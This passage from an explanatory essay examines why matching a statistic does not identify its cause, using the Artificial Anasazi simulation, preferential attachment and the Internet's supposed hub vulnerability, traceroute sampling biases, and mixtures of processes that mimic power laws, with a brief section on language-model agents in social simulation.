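with the sum taken over all years. With p = 1 this is the total of the yearly differences. With p = 2 large differences count for more, and as p goes to infinity only the largest one counts. The modellers tried all three.

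The simulated population followed the estimates closely, except that it was somewhat too low for the first 200 years and too high at its peak just after 1100. Simulated settlements clustered along the boundaries between types of land, as the real ones had, and moved northwards over time. The model did less well at placing individual settlements, and its success varied from year to year.

The simulation also failed to reproduce the valley's complete abandonment. The real valley was empty soon after 1300, but in the simulation a smaller population remained in the north. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, singled this out as the main discrepancy.

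Axtell and colleagues reasoned from this failure that if the land could still have fed some people, something other than hunger must have made those people leave. They suggested disease, or a community too small to keep up its institutions. This is a sensible way to use a model, but it depends on the simulated harvests being right for the years after 1300, and the modellers had set the average harvest to make the simulated population fit the record. Grüne-Yanoff adds that they had no independent evidence of any such "push" or "pull". They inferred it from the gap between the simulation and the record.

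### What supports the household rules?

Grüne-Yanoff mainly objects that the household rules have little support apart from the fit. He contrasts the model with engineers' simulations of car crashes. An engineer divides the car into a three-dimensional grid, measures the relevant properties of each cell, and uses the laws of motion to calculate how an impact travels from cell to cell. Such a simulation can explain why a windscreen broke where it did, because the laws and measurements have plenty of support apart from the simulated wreck looking right. In the Anasazi model, the household rules take the place of the laws of motion.

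He doubts that anyone could find the missing support. Nobody can watch the Anasazi choose a field, and they left no documents about how they did it. The modellers drew on studies of later Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers, but small farming societies differ widely in how far people help each other and share. Experiments on living people would have to stand in for a society that no longer exists and cover very different conditions, because the model applies the same rules when settlers arrive in an empty valley, when it fills up, when it slowly declines and when it collapses.

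It seems researchers would still need the simulation even if experimenters did manage all this, though Grüne-Yanoff says they would not. His own example shows why. Engineers can test steel as thoroughly as they like and still need a computer to work out what thousands of pieces of it do in a collision. Likewise, researchers with good evidence about single households would still have to calculate what many households do together.

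He also claims that indefinitely many other rules would fit equally well, but his evidence is thin. He says Axtell and colleagues got similar results with individuals instead of households, but they had only proposed this as a future refinement. Researchers who reran and altered the model have since made his point much more convincingly.

### Two numbers do most of the work

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its success depends on two parameters that set the valley's *carrying capacity*, the number of households it could feed. He compared the full simulation with an estimate that has no household decisions and sets the population equal to the carrying capacity each year. The household rules improved the fit only modestly.

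The formula for the harvest shows how the two parameters work. Before random variation from year to year, a plot yields

y × q × H

kilograms of maize, where y depends on the type of land and the year's drought index, q is the quality of the soil, and H is the "harvest adjustment", which scales every yield in the valley up or down. According to the tables in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, y is 821 in the northern and middle valley in a year of ordinary rainfall. With q = 1 and the default H = 1, the plot yields 821 kilograms, just enough for a household that needs 800.

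Janssen's best fit has H = 0.56. The same plot then yields only 460 kilograms, and it would fall short even in the wettest years, when y is 1,153. To feed a household, a plot needs better soil, with a q of at least 1.2 in the wettest years, 1.7 in ordinary ones and 2.3 in the driest. The best fit also raises the other parameter, the harvest variance, from its default of 0.1 to 0.4. This spreads yields more widely around the average, so some plots are still good enough.

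In 2010 Stonedahl and Wilensky also calibrated the model, using a *genetic algorithm*, a search program that keeps the best settings, recombines them, alters them at random and tries again. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, later tested new rules with parameters within 5 per cent of Stonedahl and Wilensky's best values, so the midpoints of the ranges they give are those best values.

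| Parameter | Default | Axtell and colleagues | Janssen | Stonedahl and Wilensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest adjustment | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Harvest variance | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Maize needed per person (kg a year) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 185 |
| Yearly chance of splitting | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Age at which splitting stops | 30 | 30–32 | 34 | 29–34 |
| Age at which household dies out | 30 | 30–36 | 38 | 40–50 |

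(The column for Axtell and colleagues gives the values that worked best over an average of 15 runs with p = 1.)

The three calibrations agree quite well about the harvest, and more closely than they appear to in the table, because whether a plot can feed a household depends on the harvest adjustment divided by the food each person needs. An adjustment of 0.64 with a need of 185 kilograms is equivalent to 0.55 with a need of 160 kilograms, which is almost exactly Janssen's value.

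The calibrations differ much more in their values for the households. Age at death ranges from 30 to 50, and the chance of splitting from 0.125 to 0.20. Even within the 2002 article, changing p from 1 to 2 widens the range for age at death from 30–36 to 25–38 but does not change either harvest value. If the population curve contained much information about how households lived, these household values would probably differ less between calibrations.

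The table also casts some doubt on the 2002 article's claim that differences among households were crucial to the fit. In the values that worked best over 15 runs, the range for the chance of splitting shrank to a single number, 0.125, the original default. Janssen's version used single values for all three household parameters. The change in the harvest was far larger.

The modellers reconstructed the climate from tree rings and sediments, not from counts of houses, so if climate and population rise and fall together, that is still some evidence that food limited the population. The harvest adjustment may not be arbitrary, because the 2002 article assumes that people could use only 64 per cent of the potential crop, after allowing for fallow land, pests and seed, and the calibrated values are close to that. The result therefore gives some support to an environmental account of the population,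 but much less to the idea that families went to the nearest free plot.

Janssen also had to choose between the model described in the article, in which households eat their stores month by month, and the program, which runs in yearly steps. He followed the program. The article has other inconsistencies, such as limiting the distance from home to farm to 1 kilometre in one table and 1,600 metres in another. Readers have to check the code to find out which rule generated the published curve.

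### Evolving the rules

Gunaratne and Garibay kept most of the model but used a program to rewrite the rule for choosing a plot. They supplied nine considerations that the program could add or subtract, including soil quality, last year's yield, distance, the presence of neighbours and whether the plot was in a different zone of the valley. The program started with 50 rules, discarded those that fitted badly, bred new ones from the rest, and repeated this for 100 generations. They ran the search 20 times.

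In 15 of the 20 searches, the best rule had a lower error than 733.6, the best that anyone had achieved by adjusting the parameters and keeping the nearest-plot rule. The winners were very different from each other:

| Rule for choosing a plot | Lowest error in any search |
|---|---|
| Best soil | 706 |
| Highest yield last year | 714 |
| Any plot in a different zone | 715 |
| Combination of six considerations | 687 |

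These differences are small. The different-zone rule won four of the searches, with errors that ranged from 715 to 753 for exactly the same rule. Chance alone can therefore move the error by more than the gap between most of the rules. (Some winning rules also involve distance, but they are hard to interpret because the paper treats a high distance score as meaning "near" in one place and "far" in another.)

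This strongly supports Grüne-Yanoff's claim that many rules fit. Gunaratne and Garibay go further. They say their results falsify the assumption that closeness was the only consideration, and they conclude that households most likely looked for better soil. They also point out that rules based on soil quality did better than the original across 100 runs with slightly varied parameters, even though the parameters came from calibrating the original rule. They add that the results agree with archaeological evidence that the Ancestral Pueblo explored their region before settling it and lived in organised communities.

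But a rule that fits better under varied parameters did not necessarily produce the pattern. Nobody doubts that Anasazi farmers cared about soil, and the archaeology supports this, but neither the archaeology nor the simulation shows that choosing plots for their soil produced the population curve. Settlement maps might help to separate the rules, since a family that wants the nearest plot will often settle in a different place from one that wants the best soil. Gunaratne and Garibay did not test their rules against the maps.

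### What Epstein concedes

Grüne-Yanoff considered it an embarrassment that so many rules can generate the same pattern. He argued that narrowing an event down to two or three possible histories brings researchers close to explaining it, but that producing thousands makes no progress. Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) replies that having several generators is "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment". Epstein now wants modellers to produce them deliberately by choosing a pattern, supplying the ingredients of possible rules and the permitted ways of combining them, and letting a program search for families of rules that fit.

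One of his examples concerns alcohol consumption in New York State over several decades. The program built rules from four factors: the pleasure of drinking, other people's disapproval, how much other people seem to drink, and personal autonomy. It could add, subtract and multiply them and take square roots. Of the eight rules he lists, the simplest used pleasure alone and fitted worst. The best-fitting rule contained square roots nested three deep, and it is hard to believe that anyone decides to drink that way.

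Epstein concedes most of his critics' point. He still calls a successful rule only a candidate explanation, and he says that when rules are fitted automatically, the empirical work shifts to choosing among the candidates, which takes new data or experiments on individuals. Matching the target gives little reason to prefer any one rule when a program has evolved all of them to match it.

Critics often ask whether a simulation's result would survive a small change in the rules. Epstein also concedes that nobody has a useful definition of a small change. We can easily say that 0.56 is close to 0.60, but not whether "take the nearest plot" is close to "take the best soil". He points out that economists have the same difficulty with their formulas for what people want. His point is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust a particular simulation. Researchers can at least try specific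 alternative rules, as Gunaratne and Garibay did.

Epstein defends having many generators by comparing them to hurricane forecasting models, which use different mechanisms and together give a range of possible paths. The comparison works for forecasting, where an average of several models may be more useful than any one of them, but it works less well for explanation. Epstein wants to explain how individuals behave so that governments can intervene, for example to persuade frightened people to accept a vaccine, but two rules that generate the same past may predict different responses to the same policy.

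He proposes choosing among candidates partly by their *cognitive plausibility*, meaning whether real people could think and act that way. This excludes the blindfolded villagers and probably the nested square roots, but still allows the nearest plot, the best soil or last year's highest yield, which all seem sensible ways to choose a field.

### Language models as simulated people

Researchers now face the same question with simulations whose agents are language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The programmer describes a person, and the language model produces what that person says or does. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, grade such simulations by whether they have a defined target, a hypothesis about which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the world, and evidence for that hypothesis. They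 cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on "believability", meaning that human or AI judges found the behaviour lifelike. They object that a lifelike agent is not evidence of why a crowd of such agents becomes polarised, since the cause could be the prompts, the network or the simulated news feed. Their scale is hard to apply. In a first trial, two reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and the paper's worked example wrongly credits the Artificial Anasazi with reproducing the abandonment of the valley. But the objection is sound, and it is more serious for language-model agents than for the Long House Valley simulation, whose household rules fit on a page and are open for anyone to dispute. Epstein similarly points out that a recording of a soprano may be indistinguishable from the singer and yet reveal nothing about vocal cords. Critics have raised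 this kind of objection to Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fitted to people's choices in psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). Even if it predicts those choices very well, it may not arrive at them the way people do.

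## Why does matching a statistic not identify its cause?

Several very different rules for choosing a field reproduced the population of Long House Valley, so the match did little to show which of them the Anasazi followed. Bayes' theorem shows how little a match of this kind can be worth:

P(rule | match) = P(rule) × P(match | rule) / P(match)

P(rule) is the *prior*, the probability that the rule is the right one before anyone runs it. P(match) is the chance of a match averaged over every rule that might be right, weighted by their priors. A match therefore supports a rule only to the extent that the other candidate rules would have failed to match.

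Suppose a rule has a prior probability of 0.10 and is certain to produce the pattern. Its rivals, with a joint prior of 0.50, are also certain to produce it. The remaining possibilities, with a joint prior of 0.40, produce it with probability 0.05.

| | Prior | Chance of a match | Prior × chance | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rivals that match | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
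| Everything else | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.62, so the rule's probability after the match is 0.10/0.62, or about 0.16. The rule was a fifth as probable as its rivals both before and after the match. Its probability rose only because the third row's fell.

More matches of the same kind would barely raise the rule's probability. Even if they eliminated the third row, it would reach only 0.10/0.60, or 0.17. Matching a statistic that the rivals usually get wrong would raise it much more. If the rule always produced this second statistic and everything else produced it one time in twenty, matching both would raise the rule's probability to 0.79.

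A modeller who has never thought of the rivals can easily leave out the second row, divide 0.10 by 0.12 and conclude that the rule is 83 per cent certain. Nobody can list every rule that might produce a pattern, so real priors are rough guesses. But a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between two rules unchanged, whatever the priors were.

### Two ways to get an exponent of 3

Power laws have unusually many possible causes, so Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, considers it often unjustified to infer a specific mechanism from a power law.

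One of the best-known causes is *preferential attachment*, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied to networks in 1999. A network consists of nodes joined by links, and a node's *degree* is its number of links. In their model, nodes arrive one at a time, and each makes m links to existing nodes. The chance that a node receives a given link is proportional to its degree, so well-connected nodes gain links faster.

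The exponent follows in a few steps. After t nodes have arrived there are about mt links, each with two ends, so the degrees add up to 2mt. A node of degree k receives each new link with probability k/(2mt). Since m links arrive at each step, its degree grows at the rate

dk/dt = m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

Ignoring chance variation, a node that arrived at time s with m links now has k = m(t/s)^(1/2). It has more than k links only if it arrived before time t × m^2/k^2. Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so a fraction m^2/k^2 of them arrived that early. Differentiating gives the frequency of each degree:

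p(k) = 2m^2 k^(−3)

This is a power law with exponent 3. Newman points out that other versions of the rule give other exponents. If web pages attract links in proportion to k + c, where k counts only incoming links and c is a constant, the exponent is 2 + c/m. The Barabási–Albert model is equivalent to setting c = m, and Newman sees no good reason for that choice. The measured exponent for links to websites is about 2.2, which requires c = 0.2m. Because the rule's exponent can be adjusted to fit the data, the fit is weaker evidence for the rule.

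The second route needs no network. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, consider things that grow exponentially until something stops them at random. Suppose savings accounts start at 1 and grow at rate g, so that after time T an account holds x = e^(gT). Customers close accounts at a constant rate r, so the chance that an account lasts longer than T is e^(−rT). To exceed x, an account has to last longer than (ln x)/g. The chance of that is

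e^(−r (ln x)/g) = x^(−r/g)

Differentiating again gives p(x) = (r/g) x^(−(1 + r/g)). If accounts grow by 5 per cent a year and customers close 10 per cent of them a year, then r = 2g and the exponent is 3.

The two routes are more similar mathematically than they look. If time in the network model is measured as ln t instead of t, each node's degree grows exponentially at rate 1/2 and the nodes' ages follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, which gives the savings formula with r = 2g. Reed and Hughes treat Yule's process, the precursor of preferential attachment, as one case of randomly stopped growth.

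But the causes are different. Nodes compete for a limited supply of new links, so giving one node a thousand extra links would slow the growth of all the others, whereas a large deposit in one savings account doesn't affect the others. Both systems have the same exponent, so measuring it can't show which kind of system produced it.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

A model can predict an exponent accurately without identifying what produced it. Yule's process predicts an exponent of about 2.5 for the number of species in a genus of flowering plants, given an average of about three species per genus. The measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. But Newman thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence, because Yule assumed that species never become extinct.

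Reed and Hughes added extinction. If each species splits at rate b and dies out at rate d, with b greater than d, the exponent for large genera is 1 + r/(b − d), where r is now the rate that sets how the ages of genera are distributed. The exponent depends on b and d only through their difference, so species that split at a rate of 0.2 and never die out give the same exponent as species that split at 0.5 and die out at 0.3. We therefore couldn't tell whether extinction happens even from a perfect measurement of this exponent.

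Random typing is a third way to produce a power law. In an argument that Newman credits to Miller, a monkey hits keys at random, and the space bar ends each word. If the 26 letters and the space bar are all equally likely, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes any particular word 27 times rarer. Word frequencies then follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.99, roughly what linguists find in real texts.

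Nobody thinks that Melville wrote this way, and Newman shows how a second statistic exposes the difference. Random typing should yield 26 times as many different six-letter words as five-letter words, and so on without limit. The lengths of the words in *Moby Dick* look nothing like that. (Pooling processes of different typical sizes, as with trips on foot and by train, is yet another route.)

### The Internet's supposed weak point

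These rival routes mattered in practice when physicists applied preferential attachment to the Internet. The Internet has a physical network of *routers*, the machines that forward data, and a more abstract network of *autonomous systems*, each run by one organisation such as an Internet provider. In *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology* (1999), Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos reported power laws in three snapshots taken between November 1997 and December 1998. The fits had correlation coefficients of 96 per cent or higher, even though the Internet grew by 45 per cent in that time.

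A high correlation on logarithmic axes is weaker evidence than it seems. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a straight line to their histogram in the usual way. The fit gave an exponent of 2.26 ± 0.02, which missed the true value by 12 times the stated uncertainty.

The finding soon led to a striking prediction. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle (2009), in *Mathematics and the Internet*, lay out the reasoning behind it:

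1. The degrees of Internet routers follow a power law.
2. Preferential attachment produces a power law, so it is a valid model of the Internet.
3. Networks that grow by preferential attachment have highly connected *hubs* at their centre. Most nodes have few links, so random failures do little harm, but an attacker who removes the hubs breaks the network apart.
4. The Internet therefore has this weakness too.

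The weakness became known as the "Achilles' heel of the Internet". *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) quotes one popular account in which the loss of a few hubs would leave "tiny groups of hopelessly isolated routers".

The mistake is in step 2. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, point out that preferential attachment implies both a power law and vulnerable hubs, but a power law can also arise without preferential attachment. The other mechanisms that produce a power law need not put hubs at the centre, so the prediction of vulnerable hubs depended entirely on having the right mechanism.

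### Hubs that traceroute invented

Step 1 was also doubtful. The router data came from *traceroute*, a program that lists the addresses a message passes through on its way to another computer. Jean-Jacques Pansiot and Dominique Grad had collected the data to study how one message could reach many receivers. They described many of the data's limitations in their paper, but most later papers cite only Faloutsos and colleagues.

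Willinger and colleagues explain that traceroute distorts the map because a router has several connections, each with its own address, so the same router can appear on two paths under different addresses. For Abilene, an American research network whose real layout is known, the degrees inferred from traceroute had little in common with the true ones.

A second error produces false hubs. Some providers use technologies that hide their internal equipment from traceroute, so two routers may appear to be directly connected even when data crosses a dozen machines between them. A whole network can then look like one router with an enormous number of links. Level 3, a large provider that used such a technology in 2002, appeared on one map with many of these highly connected nodes.

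Engineers had reason to doubt the hubs anyway. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. In the core of the network, where traffic is heaviest, a router with hundreds of links would be too slow or far too expensive, so the hubs that traceroute studies find there are false. Routers with many links belong at the edge, where they collect traffic from many slow connections, but the studies miss them because they rarely have access to enough computers there.

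The evidence for autonomous systems is somewhat better. *Power Laws and the AS-Level Internet Topology* (Siganos, Faloutsos and colleagues, 2003) found that the power law persisted for five years and also held in more complete data. Willinger and colleagues consider those data inadequate too. And because links between autonomous systems represent business relationships, even a well-established power law would be little help in identifying which machines keep the physical network connected.

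### How sampling can make a random network look scale-free

Traceroute could mislead even if it recorded every address correctly. Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002), in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, showed that tracing paths through a network can easily produce an apparent power law in its degrees, even when the true degree distribution is quite different. Clauset and Moore (2005), in *Accuracy and Scaling Phenomena in Internet Mapping*, proved this for a random network in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link.

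If the average degree in such a network is c = 100, about 95 per cent of the nodes have between 80 and 120 links. Suppose someone maps it by following the shortest paths from a single computer, recording a link only when it leads to a node not yet on the map. The first nodes visited show nearly all their links, because almost none of their neighbours are on the map yet. Later nodes seem to have few links, because the map already includes most of their neighbours.

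Once the mapper has visited a fraction t of the nodes, the fraction still missing from the map is e^(−ct). The next node visited therefore shows, on average,

M = c e^(−ct)

new links. Taking logarithms gives ln M = ln c − ct, so ln M falls steadily as the mapping goes on. Equal shares of the nodes then fall into equal ranges of ln M. About as many nodes show between 5 and 10 new links as between 10 and 20 or between 20 and 40. This is a power law with exponent 1, and it continues up to about the average degree, where it stops. With c = 100, roughly 95 per cent of the nodes appear to have a single link, although hardly any real node has fewer than 70.

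The proof shows that a map can contain a power law that the network does not. This sampling effect does not explain the Internet data very well, though. Traceroute studies put the average degree of the Internet at about 2.8, so the false power law would extend only to nodes with about three links (or a few more, if the maps miss many links). It would also have an exponent of 1, while published values for the Internet were between 2 and 3. In 2005 Clauset and Moore themselves still found the evidence for a real power law overwhelming, and worried mainly that sampling had made the exponent look too small. Willinger and colleagues consider this bias the least important of traceroute's faults for modelling the network.

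### The same degrees in a different network

Even if the routers' degrees did follow a power law, that would not imply the prediction about hubs, because many different networks share the same degrees. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) notes that randomly swapping links can leave the degree distribution unchanged. For example, if A links to B and C links to D, replacing these links with A to D and C to B leaves every node with as many links as before.

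For example, a network of 13 routers might have one router with four links, eight with two and four with one.

- *Hub in the middle.* The router with four links joins four chains of three routers each. Removing it breaks the network into four pieces of three.
- *Hub at the edge.* The same router joins three single routers to the end of a chain of nine. Removing it isolates the three single routers, but the other nine remain connected.

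No statistic that depends only on the degrees can distinguish these two networks, yet one is much more fragile than the other.

Willinger and colleagues built a larger version with the same number of nodes and links, and the same degrees, as a network grown by preferential attachment. They started with an Internet provider's problem of carrying as much traffic as possible within the limits of its equipment. They assumed that the traffic between two places is proportional to the product of their demands, that data take the shortest route, and that each router is limited by the trade-off between the number and speed of its links. They also avoided long connections, which are expensive.

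A good solution to this problem has a sparse core of fast routers with few links and puts the routers with many links at the edge. Removing one of these edge routers cuts off the customers who depend on it but hardly affects anyone else. Alderson and colleagues report that networks grown by preferential attachment carried about a hundredth as much traffic as such a design.

This engineered network is also only a possible mechanism, and it is simplified: it uses a single type of router and makes no attempt to find the best design. But its main assumption has support that preferential attachment lacked. Anyone can check a router's limits in its specifications, and Li and colleagues report that the real core is a mesh of fast routers with few links. Internet providers also do not choose their links by chance. So although nobody has tested the prediction by switching off the busiest routers,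 there is good reason to reject it.

The Internet survives random failures, as the scale-free model predicted. Willinger and colleagues attribute this to the Internet Protocol, which sends traffic around broken equipment and is not part of the model. Yet by July 2019 the publications that made the original claims had a total of over 10,000 citations, and no one had retracted them.

### Watching the links arrive

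There is better evidence for preferential attachment than matched degree distributions. In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong and colleagues measured the growth rule directly in four networks: scientific citations, the Internet, film actors who had worked together, and scientists who had written papers together.

*Emergence of Global Preferential Attachment From Local Interaction* (2009) describes the method. Researchers choose a date and count the number of nodes, N(k), with each degree k. They follow the network for a short time and count the new links, A(k), to nodes that started with degree k. The ratio A(k)/N(k) is the rate at which a node of degree k gains links. If the Barabási–Albert rule holds, a node with 20 links gains new ones twice as fast as a node with 10.

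In all four networks, nodes with more links gained new ones faster. This finding tests the step that the model repeats rather than the final distribution, and many rival models that produce the same distribution would fail the test. A random network with a faulty map, for example, gives no reason to expect well-linked nodes to gain links faster. In *The Future of Power Law Research*, Mitzenmacher (2005) asked for more work like this, complaining that researchers had "perhaps far too many models" of power laws and had done almost nothing to validate them. He suggested checking a model's assumptions against records of how a system changes over time.

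Such checks remained rare. According to *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013), most network studies have only a single snapshot, which cannot show how links arrive, so most papers infer preferential attachment from the degree distribution. Where researchers have measured the rate at which nodes gain links, they have rarely found the exact proportionality to degree that the model assumes. In one set of networks, the rate grew as k^a, where k is a node's degree and a was between 0.8 and 1.0.

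If a is 0.8 instead of 1, the degree distribution is no longer a power law. For any a below 1, the same steps as before show that the fraction of nodes with degree above k falls as e^(−B k^(1−a)), where B is a constant. This is a *stretched exponential*, which eventually falls faster than any power law. Over a limited range it can still closely resemble one, and Sornette warns that statistics alone often cannot distinguish the two. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) argues that preferential attachment combined with growth can also give a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve. Even direct evidence of preferential attachment therefore does not guarantee that it produced a power law.

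The measured rate also does not show why well-connected nodes attract links. Scientists may cite a paper because it is famous, or because they found it in another paper's references, where much-cited papers appear more often. They may also cite it simply because it is very good, in which case its early citations did not cause its later ones. Adding links to randomly chosen nodes and counting the new links that followed would be a better test of whether links attract more links.

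The model also predicts how a node's number of links depends on its age. By the formula k = m(t/s)^(1/2), a node that arrived when the network had a hundredth of its present size should now have ten times as many links as a new one, so the oldest nodes should be the hubs. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, recounts an early dispute in which data on websites did not show this strong relationship between age and degree. According to Altmann, Barabási's general defence is that the model is meant to explain only the power law, and that modellers can add other features for particular cases. Barabási also argues that something so widespread must have a simple and fundamental explanation.

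### How common are scale-free networks?

That defence depends on the pattern being widespread. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 sets of network data from many fields and found that few were genuinely scale-free. Even when they accepted indirect evidence, only 52 per cent qualified, and 43 per cent showed neither direct nor indirect evidence. The evidence was stronger for some biological and technological networks than for the rest.

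Their critics reply that the test was too strict. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues require only that the degree distribution approach a power law among the highest degrees. If F(x) is the fraction of nodes with degree above x, then F(2x)/F(x) must approach a constant as x grows, and likewise for any other multiple of x. They argue that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare" by this definition. The definition is mathematically reasonable, but it concerns a limit that no finite network reaches, so data can never fully establish whether a network meets it.

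*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) extracts smaller networks from each network by choosing nodes at random, and checks whether their degree distributions change with size as physicists expect of a scale-free system. Many real networks pass this test. Sampling only part of a network can hide a power law as well as create one, since, as *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) notes, part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free.

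The dispute is still open, and the latest work suggests that some of the classifications may be unreliable. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Since a power law usually holds only for high degrees, a program has to choose the degree at which the power law begins as well as its exponent. The exponent matters because, if it is below 3, the variance of the degrees is infinite in the idealised, infinitely large network, and some models then predict that even a barely contagious disease can spread.

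In 9.9 per cent of the sequences, the estimate could fall on either side of that boundary depending only on how many of the nodes tied at the cut-off the program included. In 10.6 per cent, two standard fitting methods gave estimates on opposite sides of it. For one network of physicists who had co-authored papers, the program estimated an exponent of about 7 when it could place the cut-off anywhere and about 4 when Wang restricted the choice. Automatically fitted estimates also have a bias about as large as their random error in networks that grew by preferential attachment.

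Usage has not changed much. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) still describes scale-free properties as "ubiquitous in real-world networks". Altmann thinks such controversies persist mostly because researchers use different methods and mean different things by a statistical law, and much less because of new findings. That seems right here, since both sides agree that many networks have a few nodes with far more links than the rest.

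Even if power laws turned up in most networks, including engineered ones, that would do little to support preferential attachment. One simple rule could be at work everywhere, but it could equally be that many different processes produce the same distribution, as happens with the bell curve when many small effects add up. In that case, finding a power law in one more network would be very weak evidence for any particular rule, because nearly all the rival rules would predict it too.

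## How can a mixture of processes at different scales look like one scale-free rule?

The pooled journeys of pedestrians, drivers and train passengers follow a power law, even though each way of travelling has its own typical distance. The same can happen with almost any processes that have different typical sizes. It takes surprisingly few of them, and they do not have to be combined very precisely.

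### Pooling exponentials

Suppose an insect walks in bouts and is equally likely to stop at any moment, at a rate of λ per second. The bout durations then follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a bout lasts longer than x seconds is e^(−λx) and the average bout lasts 1/λ seconds.

Now suppose that insects differ in λ. The chance that a bout in the pooled data lasts longer than x is the average of e^(−λx) over all the insects. Let their rates follow a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve for positive quantities in which the frequency of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The average is then

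∫ e^(−λx) × b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a) dλ = b^a / (b + x)^a = (1 + x/b)^(−a)

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. The integral is easy because e^(−λx) times e^(−bλ) is e^(−(b + x)λ), which leaves another gamma curve with b + x in place of b. When x is much larger than b, the result is a power law. Differentiating gives the frequency of each duration, which has exponent a + 1.

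With a = 1 and b = 10, the average rate is a/b, or 0.1 per second. In the pooled data, 10 per cent of bouts last longer than 90 seconds and 1 per cent last longer than 990. If every insect had a rate of 0.1, only about one bout in 8,000 would last longer than 90 seconds, and practically none would reach 990.

Long bouts come mostly from insects that seldom stop. Among bouts still going after x seconds, the average stopping rate is a/(b + x), which falls as x grows. In the mixture, each insect's own stopping rate stays constant, whereas a single insect that followed this power law would have to become less likely to stop the longer it had walked.

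Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, apply the same mathematics to learning curves. They point out that only the gamma distribution gives exactly this formula, but other distributions soon come close. The tail approaches 1/x when rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and also when they follow the right-hand half of a bell curve. These distributions have different shapes, but they all include rates very close to zero, which determine the tail.

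Real animals presumably have a lowest rate, λ_min. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Petrovskii, 2011) shows that the pooled data must then become exponential again at durations beyond about 1/λ_min. Between the short bouts and this cut-off, the curve can look like a power law.

### How few processes are enough

A mixture can also consist of a few separate processes. Suppose that their mean lengths are 1, b, b^2 and so on, and that each is q times rarer than the one before. (From here on, b is the ratio between neighbouring means.) If the lengths within each process are exponential, the pooled frequency of length x is

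p(x) = (1 − 1/q) Σ (1/(qb))^j e^(−x/b^j)

with the sum taken over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Replacing x by bx turns each term into the one before it, divided by qb, apart from the first term:

p(bx) = p(x)/(qb) + (1 − 1/q) e^(−bx)

The last part soon becomes negligible, so making x b times larger divides the frequency by qb. A power law with exponent μ would divide it by b^μ. The two are equal when b^μ = qb, or

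μ = 1 + ln q / ln b

For example, if each process is ten times as long as the last and ten times as rare, the exponent is 2.

This argument compares only lengths that differ by a factor of b. Between those lengths, the pooled curve oscillates around the power law. With b = 5.4 and q = 7.5, the curve stays within about 13 per cent of the power law, and a deviation that small is hard to see on a logarithmic graph that covers several factors of ten.

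With a limited number of processes, the curve falls away exponentially beyond the longest mean. Reynolds (2014) calculated in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks* that, with these values of b and q, three or four processes stay close to a power law over about two factors of ten. Each further factor of ten requires about 1.4 more processes. Someone with data covering two factors of ten could therefore easily mistake three processes for one scale-free rule.

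### Do mussels perform a Lévy walk?

Biologists have argued about this in young mussels, which crawl around until they settle in clumps. A clump protects its members from waves and predators, but if too many mussels gather in one area, they run short of algae to eat.

De Jager, Weissing and colleagues (2011), in *Lévy Walks Evolve Through Interaction Between Movement and Environmental Complexity*, photographed mussels in a tank once a minute, 50 of them forming clumps and 12 alone. They measured the length of each step from one change of direction to the next, and concluded that mussels perform a *Lévy walk*, in which step lengths follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 3. They tested this against a *Brownian walk*, in which step lengths follow an exponential distribution.

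The exponent was about 2. In the researchers' simulations, mussels with that exponent travelled the shortest distance before forming clumps, and mutants with a different exponent could not invade a population of them. The researchers inferred that natural selection had produced the Lévy walk.

They had rejected a mixture of Brownian walks, with mussels changing their movement to suit local conditions, because they found that the exponent stayed near 2 however crowded the mussels were. In December 2011 they published a correction. The data had included some mussels twice and left others out, the statistical fits contained mistakes, and a script error had hidden that the exponent changed with crowding. They still concluded that mussels perform a Lévy walk, especially when alone, but their argument against a mixture no longer held.

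Jansen, Mashanova and Petrovskii (2012) then fitted mixtures to the corrected data. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable values in the model and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower scores are better, so an extra adjustable value helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the 2 it adds to the score.

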